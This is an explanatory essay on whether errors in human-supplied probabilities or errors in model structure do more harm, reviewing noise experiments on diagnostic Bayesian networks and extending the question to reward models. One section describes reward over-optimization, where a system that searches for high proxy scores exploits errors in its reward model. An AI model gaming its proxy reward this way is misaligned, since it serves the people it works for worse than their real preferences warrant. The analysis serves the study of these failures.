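# Errors in Human Judgments and Errors in Model Structure: Which Does More Harm to an AI System's Decisions?

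## What counts as structure and what counts as a human-supplied number

An AI system that makes decisions for people or advises them usually relies on a model that has a structure and parameters. The structure specifies which variables or features the model includes, which of them affect which, and what form those relations take. The parameters are the numbers in that structure, such as the probability that a disease produces a symptom or the weight given to politeness when the system scores an answer. People often supply some of the structure or parameters from memory, in interviews with an engineer, or by choosing between two answers. A probability, weight, rating or comparison obtained by asking a person is an elicited judgment, and many such judgments are rough.

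In the 1990s, experiments on medical diagnosis suggested that rough numbers do little harm if the structure is right. Some people have since taken this as a reason to worry more about structure than numbers when specifying what an AI system should value. They are applying a result about one kind of model to a rather different kind, so a small example of each is useful.

### A three-variable network

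A Bayesian network consists of a directed graph of variables and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. Together, the graph and tables define one joint probability distribution. Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, call the graph the qualitative part and the tables the quantitative part. Each entry in a table is a parameter. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare*, illustrate this with three yes-or-no variables in the chain smoking → lung cancer → chest X-ray. The numbers below are illustrative, chosen to reproduce the probabilities in their example.

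| Variable | Given | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker | – | 0.40 |
| Lung cancer | smoker | 0.10 |
| Lung cancer | non-smoker | 0.04 |
| Positive X-ray | cancer | 0.95 |
| Positive X-ray | no cancer | 0.10 |

The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of the matching entries. For example, the probability that a person smokes, has cancer and has a positive X-ray is 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.038.

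Suppose a patient has a positive X-ray and nobody has asked about smoking. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of cancer is the share of all positive X-rays that come from people with cancer:

- P(cancer) = 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.04 = 0.064
- P(positive) = 0.95 × 0.064 + 0.10 × 0.936 = 0.1544
- P(cancer given positive) = 0.0608 / 0.1544 ≈ 0.39

If the patient turns out to smoke, the same steps give 0.095 / 0.185, or about 51%.

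The five numbers in the table are the parameters. The structure is the choice of the three variables, the two arrows, and the absence of an arrow from smoking to the X-ray. Leaving out that arrow means assuming that once we know whether a patient has cancer, smoking makes no further difference to the X-ray. That could easily be false, since smokers get other lung diseases that show up on X-rays. Suppose 16% of cancer-free smokers and 6.25% of cancer-free non-smokers have a positive X-ray. In this population those rates average to exactly 10%, so every number in the table is correct. Yet among patients with a positive X-ray, the network gives smokers a 51% chance of cancer when the true figure is 40%, and non-smokers 28% when the true figure is 39%. This is structural misspecification, which means that no values of the parameters would let the model represent the true process.

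Even if the original network's structure is right, an expert can get a number wrong, and the effect of a five-point error depends on which number it is. If she puts the detection rate at 90% instead of 95%, the answer for the first patient moves from 39% to 38%, but if she puts the false-alarm rate at 5% instead of 10%, it moves to 57%.

### Log-odds

Percentage points are a poor measure of errors in probabilities, and most experiments on this subject instead use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, which is 0.60 in base-10 log-odds and 1.39 in natural (base-e) log-odds.

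Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, give two reasons for adding noise to the log-odds instead of directly to the probability. Noise added directly can push a probability below 0 or above 1. And an error of 0.1 is far more serious for a probability of 0.1 than for one of 0.5, because values close to 0 or 1 can have enormous effects on a diagnosis. Noise added to the log-odds keeps the probability between 0 and 1 and changes it less near either end.

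The effect of an error in log-odds depends heavily on the base of the logarithm. An error of 1 in base-10 log-odds multiplies or divides the odds by 10, so a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.98 or 0.29. An error of 1 in natural log-odds multiplies or divides the odds by 2.7, so 0.8 becomes 0.92 or 0.60. Henrion and colleagues used base 10.

Log-odds also turn Bayes' theorem into addition. In base 10, the patient starts at −1.17 (a 6.4% chance of cancer). A positive X-ray is 9.5 times as likely with cancer as without, which adds 0.98. The sum is −0.19, or 39% again. The expert's two errors are the same size on this scale too, about 0.32 each, but halving the false-alarm rate makes a positive X-ray twice as strong as evidence, while the small change in the detection rate barely changes its strength. Log-odds therefore measure how wrong an input is, but how much the error matters depends on the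 question put to the network.

### A reward model and its human labels

A reward model is a learned function that scores outcomes or answers. Developers fit it to human judgments and then use it to train or steer another system. In the usual procedure, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in detail, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard link between their choices and the scores is the Bradley–Terry formula:

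P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring A, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The lead is the natural log-odds of the preference. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a chatbot, developers typically take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs a single number.

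The distinction between structure and parameters carries over, with some additions.

| | Bayesian network | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Variables, arrows and missing arrows, form of each relation | Features the score can depend on, form of the score, behavioral model, choice of whose preferences count |
| Human-supplied numbers | Probabilities from experts | Comparison labels, ratings, weights set by hand |

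The behavioral model is the assumption about how a person's preferences lead to their choices. It has no close counterpart in the diagnostic network, where an expert states a probability and the builder writes it down. Bradley–Terry is a behavioral model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single score determines them, only the difference in scores matters, each comparison is independent of the others, and the annotator's identity has no effect. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Skalse and Abate write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the other common models of human choice are all misspecified too.

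The choice of whose preferences count can be part of a model's structure. For example, three equal groups of labelers might rank three answers differently: the first A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. In the pooled labels, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No model that gives each answer a single score can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, and more labels would not change that. A separate model for each group would fit that group's rankings.

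The distinction between structure and human-supplied numbers is harder to apply to a large neural reward model. Henrion and colleagues counted it as an advantage of Bayesian networks that an analyst can examine structural simplifications and numerical approximations separately. This is mostly not possible with a neural reward model. It learns its features from its earlier training and from the labels, so a bad batch of labels can change what the score depends on as well as how much. Steinhardt and Evans point out in an essay on inferring preferences that machine learning is good at predicting observed signals but has less to offer on whether a model's hidden quantities are right. In a reward model, the observed signal is the label and the hidden quantity is what the person values, so a model can predict the labels well and still be wrong about the person's values.

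### Random error and systematic error

People often confuse the distinction between structure and parameters with the distinction between random and systematic error. Random error varies independently from one judgment to the next and tends to cancel over many judgments. Systematic error is in the same direction across judgments, so collecting more of them does not remove it.

A toy reward model illustrates the difference. Suppose answers differ only in whether they are correct and whether they are well written, and the model scores each answer by adding a weight for each of these qualities it has. Labelers compare pairs that differ in one quality at a time. They pick the correct answer 88% of the time and the well-written one 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives correctness a weight of 2 and good writing a weight of 1, so a correct but badly written answer scores higher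 than a well-written wrong one.

If one label in ten flips at random, the weights shrink to about 1.4 and 0.8, and with enough labels the clumsy correct answer still scores higher. Suppose instead that no labels flip, but the labelers have no time to check facts and pick the correct answer only 60% of the time. The weight on correctness then drops to 0.4 while the weight on good writing stays at 1, so the fluent wrong answer scores higher. More labels from the same people would only make the estimates of these wrong weights more precise.

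In this example, the features and the additive form are right, and the harm comes from a systematic error in the human-supplied part. But we could also classify the same failure as structural, because Bradley–Terry assumes that people choose by what they value, and these labelers chose by what they could see in a minute. A behavioral model with a term for overlooked mistakes, and a decent estimate of how often they happen, could recover the weight of 2 from the same labels. Whether the error counts as human or structural is therefore partly a choice of classification, and that choice can decide which kind of error appears to do more harm.

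An experiment's result also depends on which kinds of error it compares. A missing arrow or a missing feature is a systematic error, so its effect does not average out over more data. If the errors in the human-supplied numbers are purely random, the comparison is biased toward finding that structural errors do more harm, and part of the apparent importance of structure may be due to the difference between systematic and random error.

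### Who supplies the structure and who supplies the numbers

In the textbook account of a medical network, doctors draw the graph and the probabilities in its tables come from patient records. Hepar II, a network for diagnosing liver disease, follows this pattern. Its builders spent about 50 hours interviewing three experts about the structure, then learned the probabilities from 699 patient records, according to *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (Onisko and Druzdzel, 2024). Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*, describe this division as common. Among the 15 papers they checked, about two thirds of the structures drew on experts and about two thirds of the parameter sets came from data.

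Fifteen papers is a small sample, but the much larger review by Kyrimi and colleagues, which covered 123 healthcare papers from 2012 to 2018, found a different pattern, with most graphs as well as most numbers coming at least partly from data. Of the papers that gave the origin of the structure, 65% had learned it wholly or partly from data, and 35% had taken it from expert or published knowledge. For parameters, the split was 85% to 15%.

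Some networks take their probabilities from different sources in different tables. The childhood pneumonia network in *Predicting the causative pathogen among children with pneumonia* used records where there were enough of them. It relied wholly on experts for things that no record contained, such as how prone a child is to get severely ill. Human numbers are probably typically used like this, where there is nothing to check them against. More recently, *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tried another source, asking language models for the probabilities in eighty existing networks.

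With reward models, the machine learns most of the structure and people provide the judgments. This is nearly the reverse of Hepar II, so evidence about expert-built graphs with noisy probability tables applies to reward models only indirectly.

### What makes a decision bad

A bad decision here is one that gives the people the system serves less utility, judged by their own real preferences, than the decision that correct information would have led to. A wrong probability is not a harm unless it leads to such a decision.

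In the X-ray example, if operating on a healthy person and failing to operate on a sick one are equally harmful, the surgeon should operate when the chance of cancer exceeds 50%. The expert who moved the answer from 39% to 38% did no harm. The one who moved it to 57% caused an operation that should not have happened, which added expected harm equal to about a fifth of one such mistake. The missing arrow added about the same expected harm by raising the smoking patient's probability from 40% to 51%. In this small network, a single bad number can do as much harm as a structural mistake, and an error of any size does no harm if it leaves the probability on the correct side of 50%.

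Real decisions involve more than one threshold. Onisko and Druzdzel object to judging a network only by the probability it assigns to the true disease, because a rational choice also depends on the probabilities of the other possible diseases and on the utility of being right or wrong about each.

### The claim, and why it may not transfer

Henrion and colleagues added heavy random noise to the probabilities in networks for liver and bile disease and saw only modest losses in accuracy. They wrote that this result, together with related studies, is evidence that it is "much more important to obtain the correct qualitative information" than to quantify the relations precisely. They had measured only diagnostic accuracy, but they argued that decisions are generally less sensitive to such noise than diagnoses are, so wherever the diagnosis is robust, the decision should be at least as robust.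 In its strongest form, the claim is that rough numbers are good enough to act on if the variables and relations are right, so effort should go into getting the structure right.

Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure*, describe this view as still widespread among people who build these networks. After their own experiments, they advise builders to concentrate on structure and worry less about the overall precision of the parameters. An earlier study of the diagnostic system Pathfinder, *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, however, concluded that parameters are crucial and that experts have to provide them. Henrion and colleagues also qualified their own result. They had tested only diagnosis, expected prediction to be more sensitive, and had not tried the systematic biases that psychologists find in human probability judgments.

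The main reason to doubt that the claim carries over to reward models is that their scores are used to choose between options. A diagnostic network estimates a probability for each patient, and random errors can offset one another over many patients. But a system that optimizes a reward searches for the option with the highest score, and an option may score highly partly because of a large error in its favor.

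Suppose the true quality of candidate answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent random error with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. The top-scoring answer out of ten then falls short of the best one available by about 0.45 on average. With a thousand candidates, the shortfall is about 0.95. Random error like this only wastes part of the search. If the errors are larger among the strange answers that an extensive search turns up, further search can make the chosen answer worse.

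The score that a system actually optimizes is its proxy reward, as distinct from what people want. Over-optimization means improving the proxy past the point where the true objective starts to fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between proxy and true reward grows with the strength of optimization, along predictable curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the useful amount of optimization to the amount of human judgment behind the proxy. In a simplified model they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

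σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K measures how far the optimized system has moved from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), extra optimization buys nothing and risks over-optimization. Raising that ceiling is expensive, too: to double it, a developer has to raise the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power. In their experiments a large reward model stood in for the human judges, and smaller models learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

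The ceiling holds for any method of using the labels, even when every label is correct. It also holds when the labels are noisy in exactly the way Bradley–Terry describes. In that case, the behavioral model is right and only the human-supplied part is scarce.

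## Experiments that add noise to the numbers in Bayesian networks

Researchers have tested how much imprecise probabilities matter by adding random noise to the probabilities in a finished network's tables, leaving its graph unchanged, and measuring how much worse its diagnoses get. The results differ a good deal between studies, partly because the studies add noise on different scales. The change in odds gives a common measure. Noise with a standard deviation of σ typically changes the odds by a factor of e^σ if it is added to natural log-odds, or 10^σ if it is added to base-10 log-odds, and about a third of the odds change by more than that.

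### Pathfinder

Pathfinder is an expert system for diagnosing diseases of the lymph system. Its network contains 63 diseases and more than 100 symptoms, and it assumes that each patient has exactly one of the diseases. Keung-Chi Ng and Bruce Abramson, who had no part in designing it, tested its numbers in 1990 in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*. Earlier work gave them some reason to expect that approximate numbers would be good enough. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had found that simple linear models beat experts' judgments even with random or equal weights. Abramson had also run a 28,000-game chess tournament between sets of piece weights that were chosen by experts, learned, equal or random, and no set proved superior.

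Pathfinder behaved differently. When Ng and Abramson replaced its conditional probabilities with random ones, its output hardly distinguished one disease from another, even though its graph was still correct.

They then added normally distributed noise to the expert's probabilities and rescaled each table so that its probabilities still summed to 1. At each noise level, they made five noisy networks and ran 60 textbook cases with known diagnoses through each, which gave 300 diagnoses. They counted a diagnosis as correct if the network ranked the true disease as most probable. A year later, they repeated the experiment with a different kind of noise in a follow-up also titled *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*.

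| Standard deviation of the noise | Correct, noise added to probabilities (1990) | Correct, noise added to natural log-odds (follow-up) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.005 | 90.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.01 | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| 0.025 | 78.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.05 | 70.7% | 95.3% |
| 0.1 | 61.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.25 | 36.7% | 90.3% |

Noise of 0.005 can raise a probability of 0.001 to 0.006, which multiplies the odds by six, but it raises a probability of 0.5 only to 0.505, which multiplies the odds by 1.02. Noise does the most damage to probabilities of zero. If a symptom never occurs with a particular disease, seeing the symptom rules the disease out, but it no longer does so once noise raises that zero to 0.005.

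Ng and Abramson later decided that adding noise to zeros and ones had been a mistake, because an expert who gives those values is certain of them. In the follow-up, they left zeros and ones unchanged and added noise to the log-odds of the other probabilities. Pathfinder then looked robust, and they concluded that small changes to its numbers have little effect.

But the follow-up both protected the zeros and ones and made the noise much smaller. A shift of 0.25 in natural log-odds multiplies the odds by only 1.28. It raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.56, whereas the 1990 noise of the same nominal size would raise it to 0.75. At a probability of 0.02, the old shift is about 45 times as large as the new one. Ng and Abramson reported no run with only one of the two changes, so the last row of the table is weak evidence of how much the zeros mattered.

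Log-odds noise of 0.25 has its largest effect on probabilities near 0.5, where it amounts to about 0.06. The noise in the 1990 study was slightly smaller, at 0.05, yet only 70.7% of diagnoses were correct, compared with 90.3% in the follow-up. Most of that gap probably comes from probabilities at or near 0 and 1. Ng and Abramson also saw the two studies together as evidence that these extreme probabilities are especially important.

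They repeated every test with equal values in place of the expert's estimates of how common each disease is. This change alone cut correct diagnoses from 98.3% to 88.3%, a slightly larger drop than the largest normal noise caused in the follow-up. Using equal values is a systematic error, since it makes every rare disease too likely and every common one too unlikely.

Noise affected the diagnosis of some diseases more than others. The diagnosis of hairy cell leukemia depends entirely on the presence of hairy cells, so noise in the probabilities for that one finding did serious harm. Diagnoses that draw on many findings were less affected. In log-odds, independent pieces of evidence add up, while their independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a patient has 16 findings that each contribute 0.3 in base-10 log-odds, and each contribution has an independent error of about 0.2. The evidence totals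 4.8, but the errors total only about 0.8, because the standard deviation of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. If all 16 errors reduced the evidence, they would total 3.2 and cancel two thirds of it.

The expert's numbers were not perfect either. At the highest level of normal noise in the follow-up, the noisy network gave the true disease a notably higher probability than the original did in 18% of cases, by 0.12 on average. Nearly all these experiments treat the original numbers as correct and measure the distance from them, so they cannot show how much a network would gain from better numbers.

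### Tenfold errors in the odds

Henrion and colleagues ran the experiment that did most to establish the idea that rough numbers are good enough, and they used far more noise. They took three networks from a large model of liver and bile disease. The networks covered two, three and four diseases and had 42, 146 and 245 nodes, respectively. The numbers in the networks came from experts, who rated on a five-point scale how often a disease causes a finding.

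The networks contain three kinds of probability. A link probability is the chance that a disease, if present, produces a given finding. A leak probability is the chance that the finding appears without any of the causes in the model. A prior probability is how common a disease is. Under the networks' noisy-OR assumption, each disease that can cause a finding has its own independent chance of doing so.

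Henrion and colleagues added noise to each kind of probability separately, with σ = 1, 2 and 3 in base-10 log-odds. Noise at these levels typically multiplies or divides the odds by 10, 100 and 1,000 respectively. They made ten noisy versions for each combination of network, noise level and kind of probability, which brought the total to 273 networks, including the three originals. They ran simulated patients through all of them, for a total of 291,200 runs. Each patient appeared in five versions, from one with only the symptoms a patient would volunteer to one that included biopsy results. They measured performance by the probability that the network assigned to each disease's true state, present or absent, averaged over the cases.

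Performance fell as noise increased, but only modestly given how extreme the noise was. Noise in the link probabilities did the most harm. It lowered the probability the networks assigned to diseases that were present, but had no detectable effect when diseases were absent. Leak noise did roughly the opposite, at least up to σ = 2, and noise in the priors had a slight effect in both cases.

An example shows how a tenfold error can have so little effect. If a finding has a leak probability of 0.01 and a link probability of 0.8, its probability is 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.802 with the disease and 0.01 without it, so the finding is 80 times as likely in a sick patient. If the odds behind the link are ten times too high, the ratio becomes 98. If they are ten times too low, it becomes 29. The finding is strong evidence for the disease in both cases, but on average it is somewhat weaker evidence than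 it should be. This fits the lower confidence in diseases that were present.

The same error in the leak matters much more for a single finding, because it changes the ratio from 80 to either 9 or 790. These errors are about equally large in both directions on the log scale, so they tend to cancel over many findings.

### What the average leaves out

Henrion and colleagues also offered a more general explanation for the small losses. Suppose the true probability of a disease, given the findings, is 0.7. System A always reports 0.7. System B is very noisy, and reports 1.0 half the time and 0.4 the other half. If the score is the probability given to the truth, A earns on average

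0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

(The paper prints 0.56, which is an arithmetic error.) B scores 0.70 when it reports 1.0 and 0.46 when it reports 0.4, so it also averages 0.58. Henrion and colleagues concluded that such noise does no harm as long as the average reported probability stays the same.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the score. The average squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome is 0.21 for A and 0.30 for B. The difference is larger once somebody acts on the reports. Suppose a doctor treats whenever the reported probability exceeds 0.5, and that treating a healthy patient is as bad as not treating a sick one. With A, the doctor treats everyone and is wrong 30% of the time. With B, the doctor leaves half the patients untreated, and 70% of those are sick, so the doctor is wrong 50% of the time. The argument that decisions must be at least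 as robust as diagnoses therefore holds only if the measure of diagnosis would have reflected the damage.

The score also favors overstated probabilities. A system that reported 1.0 for each of these patients would score 0.70 and beat both A and B. Henrion and colleagues acknowledged that the score can reward a noisy network for disagreeing with the noise-free one. This weakness matters especially at their noise levels, because when σ is 1 or more, most of the disturbed probabilities end up near 0 or 1.

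Kipersztok and Wang (2001) argued in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities* that results from log-odds noise may be valid only while the noisy values still cluster around a single peak, which would rule out the noise levels that Henrion and colleagues used. They also proposed checking whether the noise changes the order of the most probable causes, instead of using the average probability. In preliminary experiments on three networks for diagnosing faults in airplane systems, they found that some networks were more sensitive than people had believed.

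The 1996 experiments also give less support than one might expect to the other half of the claim, that structure matters more. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) report the wider set of experiments, including this one, in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*. In one experiment, they reduced four grades of severity (absent, mild, moderate and severe) to absent and present, which is a change of structure, and found no significant effect. In another, they tested the networks on patients with diseases that the networks did not contain, which is a serious structural error, and performance fell "modestly". They described the effect of large noise in the numbers in much the same way. Both kinds of error were therefore fairly harmless by the same lenient measure, and the experiments did not establish that one was worse. Onisko and Druzdzel write in their companion study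 of structure that, as far as they know, nobody had systematically studied structural errors in these networks before.

### Counting correct diagnoses

Onisko and Druzdzel repeated the 1996 noise experiment on Hepar II, their liver network with 11 diseases and 2,139 parameters. Noise appeared to help by the original measure, the average probability given to the true diagnosis, which rose as noise increased. Their likely explanation is that each disease is rare and symmetric noise in log-odds tends to raise small probabilities. For example, if a disease has a probability of 5%, multiplying its odds by ten gives 34% and dividing them by ten gives 0.5%, which average 17%. A network that overstates the probability of every disease also gives a higher probability to the correct one.

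When they looked at individual patients, they saw the diseases' ranking by probability change as noise increased. A doctor would notice this, but it doesn't show in the average. They therefore switched to counting how often the most probable disease was the correct one. They did this for Hepar II and for seven smaller networks that they had learned from public medical datasets, using real patient records throughout. For each patient, they estimated the parameters from all the other patients, added noise, and tested the network on the patient they had left out.

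By this measure, all the networks lost accuracy as noise grew, and the losses began well before the noise became extreme. The networks lost little accuracy below a σ of about 0.2 in base-10 log-odds, a factor of 1.58 in the odds. The three sets of experiments can now be compared on one scale.

| Study | Noise (σ) | Typical factor in the odds | What happens to a probability of 0.8 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
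| *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, follow-up | 0.25, natural | 1.28 | 0.76 or 0.84 | Correct diagnoses fall from 98.3% to 90.3% |
| Onisko and Druzdzel | 0.2, base 10 | 1.58 | 0.72 or 0.86 | Little loss of correct diagnoses |
| Henrion and colleagues | 1, base 10 | 10 | 0.29 or 0.98 | Modest loss in average probability of the truth |

The smallest noise in the table caused the most visible damage, probably partly because Pathfinder has to pick one disease out of 63, so there are many other diseases that a small shift can move into first place. The networks in the 1996 study covered at most four diseases and had to judge only whether each was present. Chance may also play a part, since the Pathfinder figure comes from only five noisy networks, and correct diagnoses stayed at 96.3% with noise of 0.1. Still, the evidence that networks tolerate tenfold errors in the odds comes from the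 study whose measure penalized errors least. When researchers counted correct diagnoses, the safe range was closer to a factor of one and a half.

The location of the noise mattered too. In Hepar II, noise in the probabilities of laboratory results did the most harm, and noise in the disease probabilities was also important. Noise in patients' histories and physical examinations mattered less, probably because those findings are less informative. In four of the smaller networks, Onisko and Druzdzel compared noise near the disease (in its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects) with noise elsewhere. Noise near the disease usually did more damage, though not in every network.

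### Overconfident and underconfident experts

Human errors are partly systematic. Experts tend to be overconfident, giving probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence warrants. Onisko and Druzdzel simulated overconfidence by subtracting a random amount from the smallest probability in each distribution and adding it to the largest. To simulate underconfidence, they moved probability from the largest to the smallest. In all eight networks, overconfidence did the least harm, symmetric noise did more, and underconfidence did the most.

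They treat this as fairly good news, since people usually err toward overconfidence, and even speculate that it might explain why overconfidence evolved. But the two distortions differ in size as well as direction. An example is a distribution of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with a random draw of 0.5 in base-10 log-odds applied to it.

| | Most likely outcome | Middle outcome | Least likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
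| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Overconfident | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Underconfident | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The same draw moves 0.07 of probability in the overconfident case and 0.28 in the underconfident one. Overconfidence cannot move more than the smallest probability, which is often tiny. Underconfidence can also reverse the order of the outcomes, which overconfidence preserves. With a draw of 1 instead of 0.5, underconfidence would raise the least likely outcome to 0.61 and make it the most likely. Part of the reported advantage of overconfidence therefore follows from the formulas.

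The simulated expert also always exaggerates in the right direction. A real expert can be very sure of the wrong outcome, which this experiment did not test. The experiment does show that a systematic error in the numbers isn't always worse than a random one. An error that exaggerates the evidence without changing which outcome it favors can leave most diagnoses unchanged.

### Rounding, and numbers that act like structure

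People who supply probabilities often give round numbers. Onisko and Druzdzel, in *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, tested the effect by rounding all the probabilities in Hepar II to coarser and coarser scales. On a ten-step scale, for instance, every probability had to be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. They then repeated the test, but replaced every zero that rounding had created with a very small probability, such as 0.001, and subtracted the amount they had added from the probability of the most likely outcome.

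| Steps between 0 and 1 | Share of parameters equal to zero after rounding | Correct, zeros kept | Correct, zeros replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 10 | 19% | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| 5 | 28% | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 49% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 68% | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding to the nearest tenth halved the number of correct diagnoses, and nearly all of the loss came from the zeros. Whether the zeros were replaced with 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01 made little difference. Three other networks gave similar results. Onisko and Druzdzel say that with the zeros replaced, Hepar II was "barely affected" even on the coarsest scale, where every probability is either close to 0 or close to 1. That is a bit generous, since the last row shows a loss of about a fifth of the correct diagnoses. But it is remarkable that a network with almost no numerical information left could still identify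 the right one of 11 liver diseases nearly half the time.

In the smoking and X-ray network, 4% of non-smokers have lung cancer, and rounding the probability to the nearest 0.1 turns this into 0%. No X-ray, and no number of further tests, can then raise a non-smoker's probability of cancer above zero, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the evidence by zero. An entry of 0.1% would still be 40 times too low, but evidence could overcome it. Three independent findings as strong as the positive X-ray would bring the probability of cancer to 46%.

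A zero is therefore a parameter that behaves like part of the structure. Like a missing arrow, it is an assumption that evidence entered into the network can't correct. This makes it harder to say which kind of error the experiments measured. The noise in the 1990 Pathfinder experiment changed zeros, and so changed something close to structure. Log-odds noise, the method that later studies adopted, can never create or remove a zero. It therefore leaves out the error of writing 0 for "very unlikely", which may be the most harmful mistake a person can make with a number.

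Studies of classifiers that run on limited hardware support the same conclusion. *Bounds for Bayesian Network Classifiers with Reduced Precision Parameters* found that a few bits per parameter are enough for good classification. A related paper, *Bayesian Network Classifiers with Reduced Precision Parameters*, reports that people generally believe such classifiers are insensitive to errors when the probabilities are not too close to 0 or 1 and the most likely answers do not have probabilities too close to each other. Mathematical bounds on the effect of a single wrong number help explain why these conditions matter.

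### Numbers from real experts

All the noise so far was artificial. There is much less evidence on how large real people's errors are and what shape they take. Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*, come close to testing this. At a Brazilian software laboratory, they built two networks that estimate the value of a proposed feature or screen design. For each network, they filled in the larger tables twice, once with each of two methods of questioning experts. The graph, the starting probabilities and the facts about each proposal were the same both times.

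Both methods ask experts for only some of the entries in a table, because tables grow too fast for experts to supply them all. In the Weighted Sum Algorithm, experts give full distributions for combinations of causes that they can easily picture and say how much each cause matters, and the algorithm fills in the rest by weighted averaging. In the Ranked Nodes Method, experts give distributions for the extreme combinations. A specialist then chooses a formula, such as a weighted maximum or minimum, and a program searches for the weights that fit best.

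Both versions ranked the proposals that the teams had chosen at or near the top, but the probabilities behind the rankings were quite different. Perkusich and colleagues measured the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The median distance was 0.304 for features and 0.340 for designs, and the largest was 0.890. In that case, a design had a 70% chance of high value in one version and a 5% chance in the other, so the odds differed by a factor of 44.

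Either version will do if the laboratory only wants a shortlist. But if it approved every proposal with more than a 50% chance of high value, the two versions would give different answers for four of the seven features and four of the nine designs. Perkusich and colleagues warn that versions that produce similar shortlists can still lead to different conclusions when people apply thresholds or calculate expected utilities.

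Experts gave the answers they expected for 15 test scenarios. The Weighted Sum version matched 13 of them, and the other version matched 8. The experts' answers are opinions about how the network should behave, so they don't show which version is closer to the truth.

This comparison is only partly about numbers, because a weighted average and a weighted maximum relate causes to their effect in structurally different ways. The experts also worked under different conditions, with a facilitator in the room for one method and remotely on spreadsheets for the other. The study does show that one laboratory, working from one graph, can end up with probabilities that differ by much more than the factor of 1.58 that Hepar II tolerated. However, those differences are in the network's outputs, while the 1.58 refers to errors in its inputs.

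### Numbers from language models

Because experts are expensive, several groups have tried getting the probabilities from language models instead. Nafar and colleagues tested this on eighty published networks, giving the models the graph and a description of each variable. Asking about one outcome at a time usually worked better than asking for a whole distribution at once. The answers were closer to the published probabilities than a baseline that treats all outcomes as equally likely, but that baseline is easy to beat. The networks are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

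Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks with extreme probabilities and worst on those with more even ones, a sign of overconfidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The study's most useful test for comparing numbers with structure used nine classification datasets. Nafar and colleagues learned a graph from the full training data for each dataset, then filled in its probability tables in different ways. They scored the results with macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The average score was 0.71 with probabilities from the full data, 0.57 with probabilities from GPT-4o alone, and 0.50 for random guessing.

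The results varied widely between datasets. On voting records from the US Congress, the same graph scored 0.94 with probabilities from the data but 0.24 with probabilities from GPT-4o. That is worse than random guessing, which scored 0.52, and suggests that many of GPT-4o's probabilities leaned in the wrong direction. On a dataset called CAD1, GPT-4o's probabilities did slightly better than those from the data, scoring 0.87 against 0.83. A good graph did not guarantee good answers, and whether the probabilities were good enough depended on the subject.

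A small amount of data repaired much of the damage. Nafar and colleagues treated the model's probability as if it came from a number of imaginary observations and added the real ones:

p = (α q + c) / (α + n)

Here q is the language model's probability for an outcome, α is the number of imaginary observations, c is how often the outcome occurred in the data, and n is the number of real observations. If q is 20%, α is 10, and the outcome occurred in three of five real cases, the combined estimate is 5/15, or 33%. With only ten real records, combining the two sources raised the average score to 0.70, from 0.63 for the data alone. On the voting records, the score reached 0.85. The imaginary observations carry less weight as real data accumulate, so the effect of even a systematic error in the model's probabilities eventually fades.

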